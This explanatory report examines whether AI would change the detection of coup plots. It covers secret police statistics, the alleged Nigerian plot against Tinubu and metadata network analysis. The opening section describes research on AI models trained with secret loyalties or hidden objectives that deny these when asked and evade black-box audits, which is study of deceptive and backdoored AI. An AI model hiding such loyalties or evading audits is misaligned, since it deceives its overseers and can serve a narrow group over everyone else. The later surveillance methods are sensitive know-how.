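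Auditors may also be able to look inside the model. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 exercise in which four human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Lamerton and Roger cite this work as evidence that tools for examining a model's internals can recover such objectives where direct questioning fails. To compare methods more widely, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties. The models do not admit to these behaviours when asked.

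All of this is still far from the Reeves scenario. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger studied was a reaction to a particular kind of user, and it appeared less reliably when an automated auditor conducted the conversation. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* points out that favouring someone in this way is very different from planning on that person's behalf. A model that planned might hide its loyalty better, but it might also reveal it in its written reasoning, which companies can monitor.

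Undisclosed favouritism can be accidental. In July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 turned out to be consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. So an auditor who finds a bias towards one person still has to establish whether anyone put it there deliberately.

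### How views changed in 2026

In 2025 Forethought wrote that developers could train only basic, easily discovered deception into AI. By 2026 researchers no longer considered secret loyalties a distant prospect. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can already train simple secret loyalties into openly available models and that these evade black-box audits. The LessWrong essay expects a serious risk within a few years, once AI can automate AI research and pass a loyalty on to its successors. Forethought's rough research note, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), discusses possible defences.

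The essay is nevertheless more optimistic about secret loyalties than about misalignment, where an AI develops goals that nobody intended. One reason is that a single plotter is unlikely to corrupt every company's models, so a government could have models from different companies check one another. This fails if one company gets far ahead of the rest, which is more likely than not according to the essay. Forethought raised the same problem in 2025, when it warned against a single centralised AI project.

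Hall became more doubtful that a model's own refusals could restrain powerful people. After Anthropic adopted his test, he wrote that the head of a leading AI company or a powerful official could always get around a model's safeguards, and he began to look for external rules to bind such people.

People may use safeguards to gain power. A reader's comment on the Alignment Forum version of the study *AI-enabled coups* describes a cynical outcome in which leaders cite the danger of a coup to justify appointing their allies to supervise AI companies. The commenter offered this as a possibility to consider, not a forecast. Restricting access poses a similar dilemma. In 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This kept it away from many potential attackers but left a private company to decide who could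 have it.

### Who could do without other people

A head of state may not need secrecy. Davidson imagines a president who, during a confrontation with China, openly insists that military robots be programmed to obey the commander-in-chief. Each step could look lawful until the president begins to ignore the courts and legislature. A security service would have no hidden plot to discover, and the public argument over how to program the robots would be decisive.

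Generals depend on subordinates to pass their orders on to troops. Units of obedient machines would remove that dependence. Forethought suggests preserving it by giving junior officers control of small groups of machines, so that a general could command a large force only through other people.

The leaders of an AI company have the best access to training systems and unrestricted models, but they have no army. To seize power, they would have to place secretly loyal AI systems in someone else's forces, hack those forces or build their own. Such plans rely on secrecy more than a president's would, and the company's own staff, auditors and rival developers are best placed to uncover them. Military counterintelligence officers are used to watching soldiers and might see little of the plot.

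A discontented colonel or a group of retired officers would gain much less. *AI Integrity* (2026) compares people who might tamper with AI. It lists direct access to training systems as a capability of insiders, but lists only the ability to contaminate public data for terrorists. Plotters outside the AI companies have roughly the same access as the terrorists. They can use available models for planning, propaganda and perhaps hacking, and the models might replace a few specialists they would otherwise have to recruit. But as long as soldiers and their commanders are human, the plotters still have to approach some of them.

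## Cross-national statistics on secret police, political officers and coups

As long as plotters have to approach human officers, a ruler can place informers among the people they approach. Political scientists have tested whether this reduces coups, using data from many countries over several decades. They usually compare country-years, such as Syria in 1962, to see whether coup attempts were rarer in years when a country had a particular institution.

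### Political officers and armed counterweights

Matthews (2022), in *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town*, studied dictatorships between 1950 and 2010 and found strong evidence that those with political officers in their armies had fewer coup attempts. But the officers did little to defeat an attempt once it had begun. Matthews argues that political officers are well placed to hear of a plot because they serve in units throughout the army and report upwards, often through the ruling party. However, they have no force of their own, and if they miss a plot, each of them is isolated when the coup begins.

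Mozambique introduced political officers in 1978, three years after a failed coup attempt, and had no further attempts for decades despite a long civil war. It also had a strong ruling party, FRELIMO. According to earlier research, such parties reduce coup risk by sharing out jobs and settling disputes among the elite. A regime that can find enough loyalists to watch a whole army probably has a party like this, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction in coup risk is due to the political officers.

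De Bruin found the reverse for counterbalancing. Rulers who counterbalanced faced coup attempts no less often, but the attempts were less likely to succeed and more likely to turn into civil wars. She used more than 2,200 sources to compile data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. Many earlier studies had looked only at rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in power, but she also included those who fell. A reviewer for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, had also found little sign that counterbalancing prevents coups, but wanted to know whether De Bruin's result on coup success would hold with other measures of counterbalancing.

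Coup success rates are hard to interpret because detection changes which plots become coup attempts. If political officers catch the careless plotters, the remaining attempts will be better planned and should succeed more often. Political officers could then appear useless at resisting coups, partly because they detect plots well.

### Secret police

In his doctoral thesis, *The Shield & Sword of the State?*, Choulis (2021) tested whether secret police reduce coup attempts in autocracies. He counted an agency as secret police if it targeted political opponents, answered directly to the leader, kept its members and operations secret, specialised in political intelligence, and used violent methods such as torture. Of the 117 autocracies in his data, 55 had such an agency for at least a year.

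Coup attempts occurred in 270 of 4,412 country-years, or 6.1%. Choulis estimated that having secret police in the previous year lowered the chance of an attempt by 2.7 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on which factors he held constant, such as income, military spending and political unrest. This is a large difference relative to the average risk, although the 95% confidence interval for the lowest estimate runs from 0.5 to 4.8 points. Counterbalancing had no significant effect on attempts, as De Bruin also found.

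Countries with secret police may differ from others in ways these factors do not capture, so Choulis also compared each country only with itself at other times, a method called country fixed effects. Secret police still appeared to reduce coup attempts in the simplest version of this test. When he added income and military spending, the estimate shrank to about a quarter of its size and was no longer statistically significant. It became significant again when he removed military spending.

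Choulis overstates his results when he writes that the effect persists throughout his checks, since one estimate is statistically insignificant. But that estimate is weak evidence against the effect, because missing data on military spending cut the sample from 996 country-years to 420. Its margin of error runs from a two-thirds reduction in the odds of a coup attempt to a doubling.

Coups can also affect secret police, since new rulers often abolish the agency that served their predecessor. Choulis tried to separate the effect of secret police on coups from the reverse effect by estimating both together. The method works only if some factors that lead rulers to create secret police have no direct effect on coups. He used political instability and military rule, among others, but his results elsewhere link both to coup attempts. The test therefore does not establish which way the effect runs.

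Knowing whether a country has secret police also improves coup predictions only slightly. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, adding this information raised the model's score from 0.76 to 0.77.

Choulis could record only whether secret police existed, which is the main limitation for judging AI. Reliable figures on their size are rare. For example, estimates of the staff of Iran's SAVAK in the mid-1970s range from 3,120 to 60,000. His data therefore cannot show whether better-informed services prevent more coups. The data also cannot separate the effect of surveillance from the effect of fear, because secret police also torture and imprison people, which may deter officers who would never have been caught.

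Evidence on protest gives the theory some support. *Preventing Dissent* (Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl, 2024) studied 111 non-democratic countries from 1962 to 2010 and found that secret police reduced protest, even in comparisons of the same country over time. Protesters and plotters both need to organise without the authorities finding out. But officers already know one another, meet every day and have weapons, so secret police may be less effective against them than against protesters.

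### Which rulers create these services

Many dictators do without secret police, which is puzzling if secret police prevent coups. According to Mehrl, Pfander and colleagues (2025), in *Guardians of the Regime*, secret police existed in about a quarter of the years of military and personal rule and in less than half of the years of party rule. To learn when rulers create them, the researchers examined 120 autocratic countries from 1951 to 2018 and found 31 cases of a new secret police force.

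The study started with 44 possible predictors and used LASSO, a statistical method that discards those that add little. Several of the remaining predictors were threats, including protest, organised opposition movements, military disputes with other states and successful coups in neighbouring countries. Others reflected a ruler's means: national wealth, military spending and personal power over the regime. Coup attempts at home were not among the remaining predictors. The list is based on only 31 cases, so a few more cases could change it.

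These findings suggest that Choulis's estimate could be wrong in either direction. Rulers who are rich and dominate their regimes may face fewer coups anyway, which would make secret police look more effective than they are. Rulers who face protest and hostile neighbours may face more coups, which would make secret police look less effective. Choulis allows for income, military spending and unrest, but it is much harder to measure how firmly a ruler controls his officers.

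The problem is clearer for counterbalancing, because Mehrl and colleagues cite several studies in which a higher risk of a coup led rulers to create presidential guards and militias. If rulers with such forces were already in more danger, the forces could have deterred some attempts even if these rulers faced about as many as rulers without them.

The same problem affects De Bruin's finding that coup attempts become more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new force. The force may have provoked the army, or the ruler may have created it because he rightly expected trouble. Ghana appears to be a case of provocation. Choulis describes the officers' overthrow of President Kwame Nkrumah in 1966 as a pre-emptive response to his efforts to build paramilitary forces and units from his own ethnic group. De Bruin compared Ghana with Sierra Leone, Mali and Cuba, and her cases suggest that the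 type of force matters, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*.

### Fragmented services and weak intelligence

A ruler who fears a coup may weaken the services that could warn him of one. Greitens, in *Dictators and their Secret Police*, argues that autocrats cannot fully protect themselves against both coups and popular unrest, because each danger calls for a different way of organising internal security. They guard against coups by having several rival agencies, recruited from a narrow social group, so that no agency can seize power alone and the agencies cannot easily combine. A single agency recruited from across society is better for dealing with unrest, because it can collect and piece together information about the population. The rulers who worry most about coups therefore end up with poorer intelligence.

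Saddam Hussein's Iraq had several intelligence agencies and separate armed forces such as the Republican Guard, and no authority coordinated them. East Germany relied on one agency, the Stasi. Greitens calculates that East Germany had one internal security officer for every 166 people, while Iraq had one for every 5,090. Rulers can change how their security services are organized. Chile's military regime began with competing services in 1973 and moved to a single coordinated agency in 1977.

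Greitens writes mainly about intelligence on ordinary citizens. Rival agencies may do better at detecting coup plots, since each has a reason to report disloyalty in the others. But they may also withhold information from one another, and two agencies could each hold part of the evidence for a plot that involves both a tank regiment and the interior ministry. Choulis cites research by Böhmelt and Pilster suggesting that fragmentation can also make a coup more likely if it leaves no force strong enough to resist one.

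Coup-proofing may not keep rulers safe in the long run. Albrecht's *The Myth of Coup-proofing* finds that coups in the Middle East and North Africa became rarer between 1950 and 2013, but a ruler's risk of falling to one during his time in office stayed constant, even in coup-proofed autocracies. Coup-proofing ended runs of successive coups and gave rulers more time. Plotters then tended to strike either just after a change of power or when a ruler had been in office so long that he had become a lame duck.

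Greitens's argument could explain this result, since fragmented services might leave a ruler poorly informed however long he stayed in power. But Albrecht considers coup-proofing as a whole, so his finding does not show that detection in particular failed.

It is also compatible with Choulis's estimate, because Choulis measured the risk of an attempt in a single year. For example, a ruler with a 5% risk of being overthrown each year has a 40% chance of falling within ten years. If better intelligence halves the annual risk but he stays for twenty years, his chance of falling in that time is also 40%.

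### Foiled plots that the data miss

The studies of political officers, secret police and counterbalancing count coup attempts, which researchers record fairly well. Records of foiled plots are much worse. In *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups*, Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers (2023) searched for coups and plots in Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia between 1949 and 1968. They used memoirs, regional newspapers, specialist histories, and declassified American and British documents, and finished their own list before consulting existing coup datasets. Every successful Syrian coup they found was already in at least one dataset. They also found 40 plots and rumours, whereas the two datasets that include such cases had six each.

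| Plots and rumours, 1949–1968 | Center for Systemic Peace | Cline Center | Ben Hammou and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syria | 4 | 5 | 19 |
| Jordan | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The two datasets included only plots that the *New York Times* or *Keesing's*, a digest of world news, had reported. In 1955 the Saudi authorities uncovered a plot by Egyptian-trained officers to abolish the monarchy and executed the plotters, but neither publication covered it. Jordan has a reputation for avoiding the coups of that period, yet its government uncovered at least four plots in 1963 alone.

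These gaps make it impossible to calculate a detection rate from the existing datasets. In the Cline Center's data, about a quarter of coup events in the three countries were plots that never became attempts. In Ben Hammou and colleagues' list, the share was 65%. Neither share is a detection rate, because some plotters gave up without being discovered and some governments invented plots. In Iraq in 1979, for example, Saddam Hussein used a doubtful allegation of a plot to purge his rivals.

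Worldwide counts are also still changing. A version of the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* covering the years to 2023 listed 205 conspiracies, and the current version, which runs to early 2026, lists 281. In one recent update, the Center added 67 coup events, 47 of which it found by checking another research group's dataset.

Without reliable counts of plots, researchers cannot tell why countries with political officers or secret police have fewer coup attempts. The services may catch more plots, or military officers may form fewer. Ben Hammou and colleagues note that a government can also suppress news of an attempt that collapses quickly or never reaches the capital, so some failed attempts may go unreported. Secret police probably make such suppression easier, so they may appear to prevent some attempts that they only helped to hide.

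### If AI improves detection alone

If AI helped security services find plots and changed nothing else, these studies suggest that autocracies would have fewer coup attempts, but they do not show how many fewer. Choulis compared countries with and without secret police, whereas AI would often improve an existing service. Software might reveal much more to a service with few informers than to one that already has informers in every barracks.

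Rulers would still need forces to resist the plots they missed. Suppose a ruler faces a 6% chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so his annual risk of being overthrown is 3%. If AI halves the number of attempts, the risk falls to 1.5%, or to 2.1% if the remaining attempts are better planned and 70% of them succeed. Even that reduction could disappear if he trusted the AI enough to disband his presidential guard.

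AI might also ease the conflict that Greitens describes. Rival services could feed their records into a shared system that compares them, without the agencies having to merge. But whoever ran that system would know what every service knew, and rulers divide their services so that no one is in that position.

Cheaper surveillance might spread to governments that could not previously afford it, since wealth and military spending are among the predictors of new secret police forces. Many of these governments would be in sub-Saharan Africa, where Choulis and colleagues found that secret police were far less common than in Europe and Central Asia. But a weak ruler who can afford a secret police force may still not create one, because officers would see it as a bid for more power and might overthrow him first.

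The coup data that Matthews and Choulis used to study political officers and secret police end in 2010, when plotters had to rely on people for work that AI may now do. These institutions may seem effective partly because they catch messengers, planners and other helpers. If plotters no longer need such people, informers would hear less, and past results would overstate how well political officers and secret police now protect a ruler.

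Most of this evidence also comes from dictatorships. De Bruin says her book concerns countries where norms against coups are weaker than in the United States. None of the studies tests whether closer monitoring of officers would reduce coup attempts in an established democracy, where attempts are already rare.

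## Case records of how security services watch their own armed forces

The coup statistics record little more than whether a country had secret police. Archives, court files and news reports show how these services work, and therefore which of their tasks AI could take over.

### Informers, vetting, postings and wiretaps

East Germany's Stasi had a department for the armed forces, with officers stationed in the barracks. Before approaching a soldier, they studied his record, friends and weaknesses. If he agreed to inform, he usually signed a pledge and chose a cover name, and he then met his handler in secret. In the Soviet army, the KGB officers attached to a unit wore military uniform but answered to the KGB, so a disloyal commander could not stop their reports. Political officers reported separately through the Communist Party.

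AI could do much of the desk work in such a system. It could compare thousands of reports and flag that informers in two garrisons had mentioned the same dinner, or that nobody else had confirmed one informer's stories. It might also identify potential recruits. But an informer is useful because plotters trust him enough to invite him to the dinner, and that trust often comes from years of serving together.

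Saddam Hussein had even more channels of information in Iraq, where Quinlivan describes rival agencies that watched the army and one another and reported separately to the leadership. Saddam also filled the posts that matter most in a coup with relatives and men from his own region. This kind of vetting relies on an officer's family ties instead of his views, which are harder to discover. AI would add little to it, since a ruler already knows who his relatives are. Such vetting is also unreliable. Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law who had helped build Saddam's security apparatus, defected to Jordan in 1995.

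In 1996 the Iraqi security services broke up a group of officers who were plotting with CIA-backed exiles. According to Andrew and Patrick Cockburn's *Out of the Ashes*, the Iraqis captured secure satellite equipment that the CIA had supplied and used it to tell the agency's officers in Jordan that the plotters were under arrest.

Venezuela brought in Cuban advisers. According to a 2019 Reuters investigation, two agreements signed in 2008 let Cuba train Venezuelan intelligence agents and help reshape the military counterintelligence service, now known as the DGCIM. The service turned to watching Venezuela's own soldiers. It placed agents in barracks, where they kept files on suspected troublemakers, and tapped senior commanders' phones. Cuba has denied running security operations in Venezuela.

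AI would save the most labour in wiretapping, because software can transcribe every call and translate those in languages that the listeners do not speak. Wiretapping works less well on commanders who assume that someone is listening. It also does not ensure that the listeners themselves are loyal to the government. For example, General Manuel Cristopher Figuera, once second in command of the military counterintelligence agency DGCIM, was running Venezuela's civilian intelligence service when he sided with an opposition uprising in April 2019.

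A ruler can also break up a suspected group by transferring its members, which requires no proof. Cameroon's president, Paul Biya, tried this in April 1984 by ordering northern members of his palace guard to new posts. He may already have heard of a plot. The plotters in the guard rebelled at once, and loyal troops defeated them only after heavy fighting in the capital. Biya was still using postings in August 2023, when he announced a reshuffle in his defence ministry on the day that officers in neighbouring Gabon overthrew their president. AI could plan such transfers, for instance by listing officers who have served together for too long, but northern guardsmen would still notice that northerners were being moved.

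### The alleged Nigerian plot

In late September 2025, Nigerian authorities began arresting people they suspected of planning to overthrow President Bola Tinubu. Premium Times' *Coup Series Round-Up* (2026) summarises sixteen articles based on about 7,400 pages of investigation records, including suspects' statements, chats, and bank and hotel records. Security agencies compiled these records with a prosecution in mind, as Premium Times (2026) noted when it announced the series, so the records mainly set out the case against the suspects.

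Six defendants, including a retired major general, are on trial in Nigeria's Federal High Court. Africanews' *Nigeria sets up court martial over alleged 2025 coup plot* (2026) reports that a court martial is trying 36 serving members of the armed forces in closed session. The defendants in both courts have pleaded not guilty, and the accusations remain unproven.

The alleged leader is Colonel Mohammed Ma'aji, an infantry officer who had twice failed to become a brigadier general. Premium Times' *Why I Planned Coup Against Tinubu* (2026) quotes a signed statement in which he traces the idea to 2023, towards the end of the previous president's term. He wrote that he and his fellow officers shelved it because they lacked money, logistics and men. He revived it after missing promotion again in 2024, when junior officers pressed him to act.

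Several people said in their statements that they had known of the plan and kept quiet. Lieutenant Colonel Shamsuddeen Bappah said that he and Ma'aji had talked for four or five years about changing the government. He began to doubt that a man who was disloyal to his wife could run Nigeria "without betrayers", according to Premium Times' *What Longtime Allies Reveal About Alleged Coup Leader's Life* (2026), but he kept attending meetings. Investigators allege that his task was to seize a battalion's base.

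Bayawo Abdullahi, a naval officer, decided that Ma'aji was a joker and stopped answering his messages. Premium Times' *How Coup Suspect Mocked Tinubu After Independence Day Parade Was Cancelled* (2026) reports that Abdullahi regretted not reporting the plan and said he had not known whom to tell. Premium Times' *Coup Suspect Reveals His Alleged Drafting to Recruit Financiers and What Followed* reports that Erasmus Victor, a retired naval captain, suspected a swindle because rich men who had paid for a coup would struggle to complain to the police if the money vanished. Victor also told investigators he had warned Ma'aji that modern communications would make a coup hard to hide.

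Suspects in custody have good reason to exaggerate their doubts about the plan, but not to invent their failure to report it, because prosecutors treat that failure as a crime in itself. If their statements are true, people can think a plot foolish, or even fraudulent, and still not inform on a friend. The authorities had arrested 40 people by February 2026. If all 40 knew of a plot, and the exposure formula held, a chance of only 1.7% that each person would give it away would have made exposure as likely as not.

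### What exposed it

Senior officials told Premium Times that one officer with direct knowledge of the coup plan reported it to the army chief, General Olufemi Oluyede, because he feared being implicated as an accessory to treason if he stayed silent. At about the same time, the State Security Service (SSS), Nigeria's domestic intelligence agency, told Oluyede that it had separate intelligence about disloyal officers. The newspaper's account, *How the Coup to Topple, Kill Tinubu Was Uncovered and Foiled* (2026), does not explain how the SSS got its information, which may have come from another informer or from electronic surveillance.

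The officer's fear was reasonable, because the charges in the Federal High Court include failing to tell the authorities about planned treason. Such a law gives everyone who hears of a plot a reason to report it before someone else does, which raises the risk to plotters without any surveillance technology.

Ma'aji's arrest also relied on people who knew him. Premium Times' *How Alleged Coup Leader's Hidden Motivation Led Him Into Arrest Trap* (2026) quotes his statement, in which he said that Oluyede telephoned him on 29 September and urged him to hurry to a meeting about his promotion. He drove there "with very high morale". The general discussed his career, gave him $1,000 for his welfare and sent him off with the chief of defence intelligence, supposedly to collect a message. At the intelligence headquarters, a brigadier general began questioning him about the plot. Ma'aji denied knowing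 of any plot, and learned that a lieutenant accused of plotting with him was already in custody.

AI might have worked out that a promotion would lure Ma'aji, but his colleagues already knew this. The ruse worked because he believed the head of the army.

### What the digital records added

*How we uncovered plot to overthrow Tinubu, Army tells court* (Nnochiri, 2026) reports the April 2026 testimony of a military police investigator whose name the court withheld. He said that Oluyede received an intelligence report, that investigators judged it credible, and that they then arrested Ma'aji and took his phone. He said they also found a notebook at Ma'aji's home that contained operational plans, the names of officials to kill, and changes to make after the coup succeeded.

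Forensic analysis of the phone turned up code words and links to other suspects. Bank statements and records from the financial crimes agency led the team to a company called Purple Wave, which the investigator described as a conduit for the plot's money. Receipts showed where the group had met. On this account, investigators found the digital records that prosecutors have shown the court after the first arrests. The records helped them identify more suspects and gave prosecutors evidence that did not depend on confessions.

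Some of the records already existed while the alleged plot was under way, so better software might have found them sooner:

| Evidence | How investigators obtained it | Could AI have found it before the arrests? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The officer's warning | He went to the army chief | No |
| Notebook | Search of Ma'aji's home | No, because it was on paper |
| Chats and code words | Ma'aji's phone | Only if the service already had access to the phone |
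| Payments | Banks and the financial crimes agency | Possibly, but they were labelled as business |
| Meetings | Hotel receipts | Possibly, but only once someone suspected the guests |

The payments show how hard an early search would have been. The investigator listed ten payments made from Purple Wave's account between 19 September and 2 October, totalling 780 million naira (about half a million dollars). The account entry describes the first as part payment for clearing debris along a coastal corridor. The investigator said the money went to the plot instead, but bank software would have detected only a large payment to a contractor. The last two payments, worth 180 million naira, are dated after Ma'aji's arrest. They may have gone to plotters who were still free or been ordinary business payments, which would weaken the claim that the others were for the plot.

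Victor said he had installed an encrypted messaging app at Ma'aji's suggestion and used it only to talk to Ma'aji and Bappah. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading messages in transit, but investigators who hold an unlocked phone can read what is stored on it. The officer's warning led investigators to the right phone among the tens of thousands that Nigerian soldiers carry.

AI would have helped most after the arrests. A current language model could read all 7,400 pages within hours, match nicknames to people, and compare each statement with the bank and hotel records. Military investigators questioned Ma'aji from October until February. Faster analysis could help a great deal in the first days, when other suspects can still flee. Bappah was already on the run when Ma'aji was arrested, and Timipre Sylva, a former state governor whom prosecutors accuse of financing the plot, is still abroad.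 Sylva denies any involvement.

AI would have done less for the plotters. Investigators allege that they divided up propaganda, fundraising, reconnaissance, logistics and military tasks. AI could have written the propaganda and drafted the plans for a new government. It could not have held a battalion's base or replaced the electrician at the presidential villa who is among the defendants. According to the prosecution, Ma'aji also paid clerics for divination, which meant more people knew about the plot but added no soldiers to it. The man who went to Oluyede was an officer, and a plot of this kind needs officers more than anyone else.

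### Warnings that came to nothing

The Defence Intelligence Agency had already held Ma'aji overnight in 2023 over an allegation that politicians were using him to disrupt that year's elections. By his account, the agency searched his phone, found no evidence and released him with an apology. But he also says the idea of a coup dates from 2023, and Bappah recalled him saying in 2022 or 2023 that the military would take over.

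It is unclear whether the agency missed something. The allegation was about the elections, not a coup, and Bappah remembered the remark from a meeting at a guest house, so the phone may have held no evidence. AI could have searched it more thoroughly. It could also have kept the allegation on file and flagged it again in 2024, when the suspected officer missed his second promotion. But many colonels miss promotion, and most of the officers a service watched for that reason would be loyal.

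Mikhail Gorbachev had a much clearer warning in 1991. On 20 June the mayor of Moscow, Gavriil Popov, visited the American ambassador, Jack Matlock, and passed him a note saying that a coup against Gorbachev was in preparation. Popov wrote it down because he feared hidden microphones. Matlock wrote back to ask who was behind it, and Popov named four men, including the defence minister and Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB. Matlock recounts in his memoir, *Autopsy on an Empire*, that he warned Gorbachev the same day without giving the names, and that Gorbachev laughed it off. Three of the four men joined the committee that deposed Gorbachev two months later.

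Better analysis would not have helped much, because the warning was already specific and reached Gorbachev within hours. He did not believe it, and he could not easily have checked it because Kryuchkov ran the service that would normally investigate such a report.

### Confessions and official accounts

Much of what is known about the Nigerian case comes from statements that suspects made in custody. The six defendants in the Federal High Court said that investigators had coerced them and denied them lawyers, and that their written statements differed from the video recordings. In November 2026 the judge rejected the claims of coercion and torture and admitted both the statements and the videos, according to Nnochiri's *Court admits FG's evidence against six alleged coup plotters* (2026). The ruling allows the court to consider the statements but does not establish that they are true. Channels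 TV reported that in earlier footage of three defendants, two admitted knowing of the plot and the third denied it.

In 1995 a Nigerian military tribunal convicted Olusegun Obasanjo, a former head of state, over an alleged plot against the dictator Sani Abacha. A colonel who had implicated him later said he had done so falsely, under torture. In Venezuela, Captain Rafael Acosta Arévalo died in June 2019 after the military counterintelligence agency, the DGCIM, arrested him on suspicion of plotting. He had appeared before a judge in a wheelchair, with signs of torture. An AI system trained on case files like these to recognize plotters would also learn the interrogators' mistakes.

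Officials have their own reasons to shape the story. In October 2025 Nigeria's Defence Headquarters described the arrests as a routine disciplinary matter, and it acknowledged a plot only in January 2026. The defence minister, Christopher Musa, later said the early silence was meant to avoid alerting other suspects, according to African Business' *Nigeria roiled by alleged coup plot to topple Tinubu* (2026). That is plausible, but the silence also spared the government embarrassment. Musa was chief of defence staff at the time of the alleged plot and says the plotters meant to arrest or kill him. He insists the plot was genuine, and in Premium Times' *Coup Plot Real, Suspects Now On Trial, Says Defence Minister* (2026) he attributes it to greed, whereas Ma'aji spoke in his statement of patriotism and the hardship of soldiers.

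Different branches also compete for the credit. *How DHQ Operatives Foiled Bloody Coup Plot Targeting Nigeria’s Top Leaders* (2025), from the press-release agency PRNigeria, cites security sources who said that Defence Headquarters' counterintelligence had uncovered the plot without help from any other agency. The officials who spoke to Premium Times credited the army and the SSS, and said that Musa and the chief of defence intelligence heard about the operation only afterwards. Ma'aji's statement fits neither version well, since he describes the army chief and the chief of defence intelligence luring him into custody together. Premium Times' officials also date the operation to 30 September, a day after he says he was arrested. The dispute matters for judging AI because an agency that wants a bigger surveillance budget has a reason to play down an informer's role.

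Security services rarely publicise the plots they miss. Tinubu replaced most of his military chiefs that October, and a senior official told the AFP news agency that such a plot normally means "there is a gap in intelligence", as DW reported. Even that gap became public only because the authorities eventually made arrests. If Ma'aji's statement is true, the services failed to uncover the plan he shelved in 2023 even though they had him in custody and had his phone. If he had given up after that, the plan would probably not appear in any archive or coup dataset.

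## Tests of AI and metadata analysis for finding covert groups

In the Nigerian case, investigators started with one officer's warning and worked outwards to a phone, a company and more suspects. Researchers have tested how well software does this kind of work, with and without an initial warning. Their data come mostly from volunteers' phones, criminal investigations, online forums and simulated offices, and hardly any come from coups. The researchers usually knew the right answer in advance.

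### From a table of contacts to a map of a group

Suppose a security service knows which of four officers attended each of three meetings, but not what anyone said. It records 1 for present and 0 for absent.

| | Meeting 1 | Meeting 2 | Meeting 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officer A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Officer B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Officer C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Officer D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The service then counts the meetings that each pair of officers both attended. For A and B, it multiplies their entries for each meeting and adds the results: (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 2. Multiplying the table by its transpose, which is the table with rows and columns swapped, does this for every pair at once.

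| Shared meetings | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | – | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

This second table describes a network in which a link joins any two officers who shared a meeting. Analysts often calculate betweenness centrality to find who connects people who are otherwise separate. They take each pair of people, find the shortest chain of links between them, and give a point to everyone between them on it (or a fraction of a point if several chains are equally short). Here, the shortest chains from A to D and from B to D both run through C. C therefore scores 2 and the others score 0, although A and B attended as many meetings as C.

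The scores would be the same whether C was carrying messages between two parts of a plot or was the regimental doctor. They also depend heavily on complete records. If the service had failed to notice C at the second meeting, the network would split into two unconnected pairs and his score would fall to 0. It would also be 0 if D had been at the second meeting, because then all four officers would have met one another.

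The sociologist Healy (2013), in *Using Metadata to Find Paul Revere*, applied the same steps to Boston before the American Revolution. He wrote as a fictional British analyst in 1772 whose only information is a table showing which of seven groups each of 254 people belonged to. Paul Revere, later famous for riding to warn of a British advance, had the highest betweenness score, at 3,839. The next highest was 2,185. He came fourth on eigenvector centrality, which gives people credit for having well-connected contacts, just behind three men who tied for first.

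The exercise shows how much a simple list of memberships can reveal, but hindsight makes it look more impressive than it is. The table came from an appendix by David Hackett Fischer, a historian who already knew which Bostonians and groups had mattered. One of the seven "groups" was a list of enemies, so the people on it were already suspects. An analyst in 1772 would have had to start with all of Boston, including its churches, trades and families, and Revere might not have stood out.

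Healy's rankings also miss Samuel Adams, one of the main leaders of the resistance to Britain. Adams belonged to four of the seven groups but is not among the top names on any of the three measures Healy calculated.

### What telephone records reveal

Telephone companies hold similar tables for whole countries. Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University studied 823 volunteers who installed an app that recorded the number, time and length of their calls and texts, but not the content. According to Akpan's *The secret things you give away through your phone metadata* (2016), the records covered 251,788 calls and 1,234,231 texts. Using free online sources, the researchers could match 32% of the telephone numbers they checked to a name. A $19.95 records service and 70 minutes of Google searches raised this to 82%.

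The researchers could also infer private facts. One volunteer had spoken to cardiologists and called a hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats, and the researchers later confirmed that the volunteer had a heart condition. An earlier test with 546 participants, *MetaPhone: The Sensitivity of Telephone Metadata* (Mayer and Mutchler, 2014), assumed that people belonged to the religion whose organisations they called most. This was right for 11 of the 15 people whose religion could be checked.

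Inferences like these work because some phone numbers have a single purpose. Few people call a heart-monitor hotline unless they have a heart monitor. Coup plotters have no such number to call, and most of the people they contact are colleagues they would contact anyway.

Phone records are more useful to a service that already has a suspect. At the time of the Stanford study, the US National Security Agency (NSA) could examine the records of everyone who had been in contact with a suspect's phone, and of everyone in contact with those people. Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016) reports the researchers' estimate that such a search could cover roughly 25,000 people. Earlier rules allowed a third step, which could have reached 20 million people, according to Akpan.

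Many of the links found by searching phone records are meaningless. In *MetaPhone*, Mayer and Mutchler (2013) found that only one pair of their volunteers had ever called each other, but 17.5% of the volunteers were linked through a single number, T-Mobile's voicemail. Others were linked because the same telemarketer had called them.

An analyst can delete phone numbers used to contact almost everyone, which in an army would include those of the duty desk and the transport office. But a chief of staff also contacts almost everyone, so this filter might remove the plotters most likely to succeed.

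### Finding one person in a million

Even coarse location records can single out most people. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues (2013) analysed fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people. The records located each person only to the nearest hour and phone mast, but four points, each a time and a place, were enough to distinguish 95% of people from everyone else in the data.

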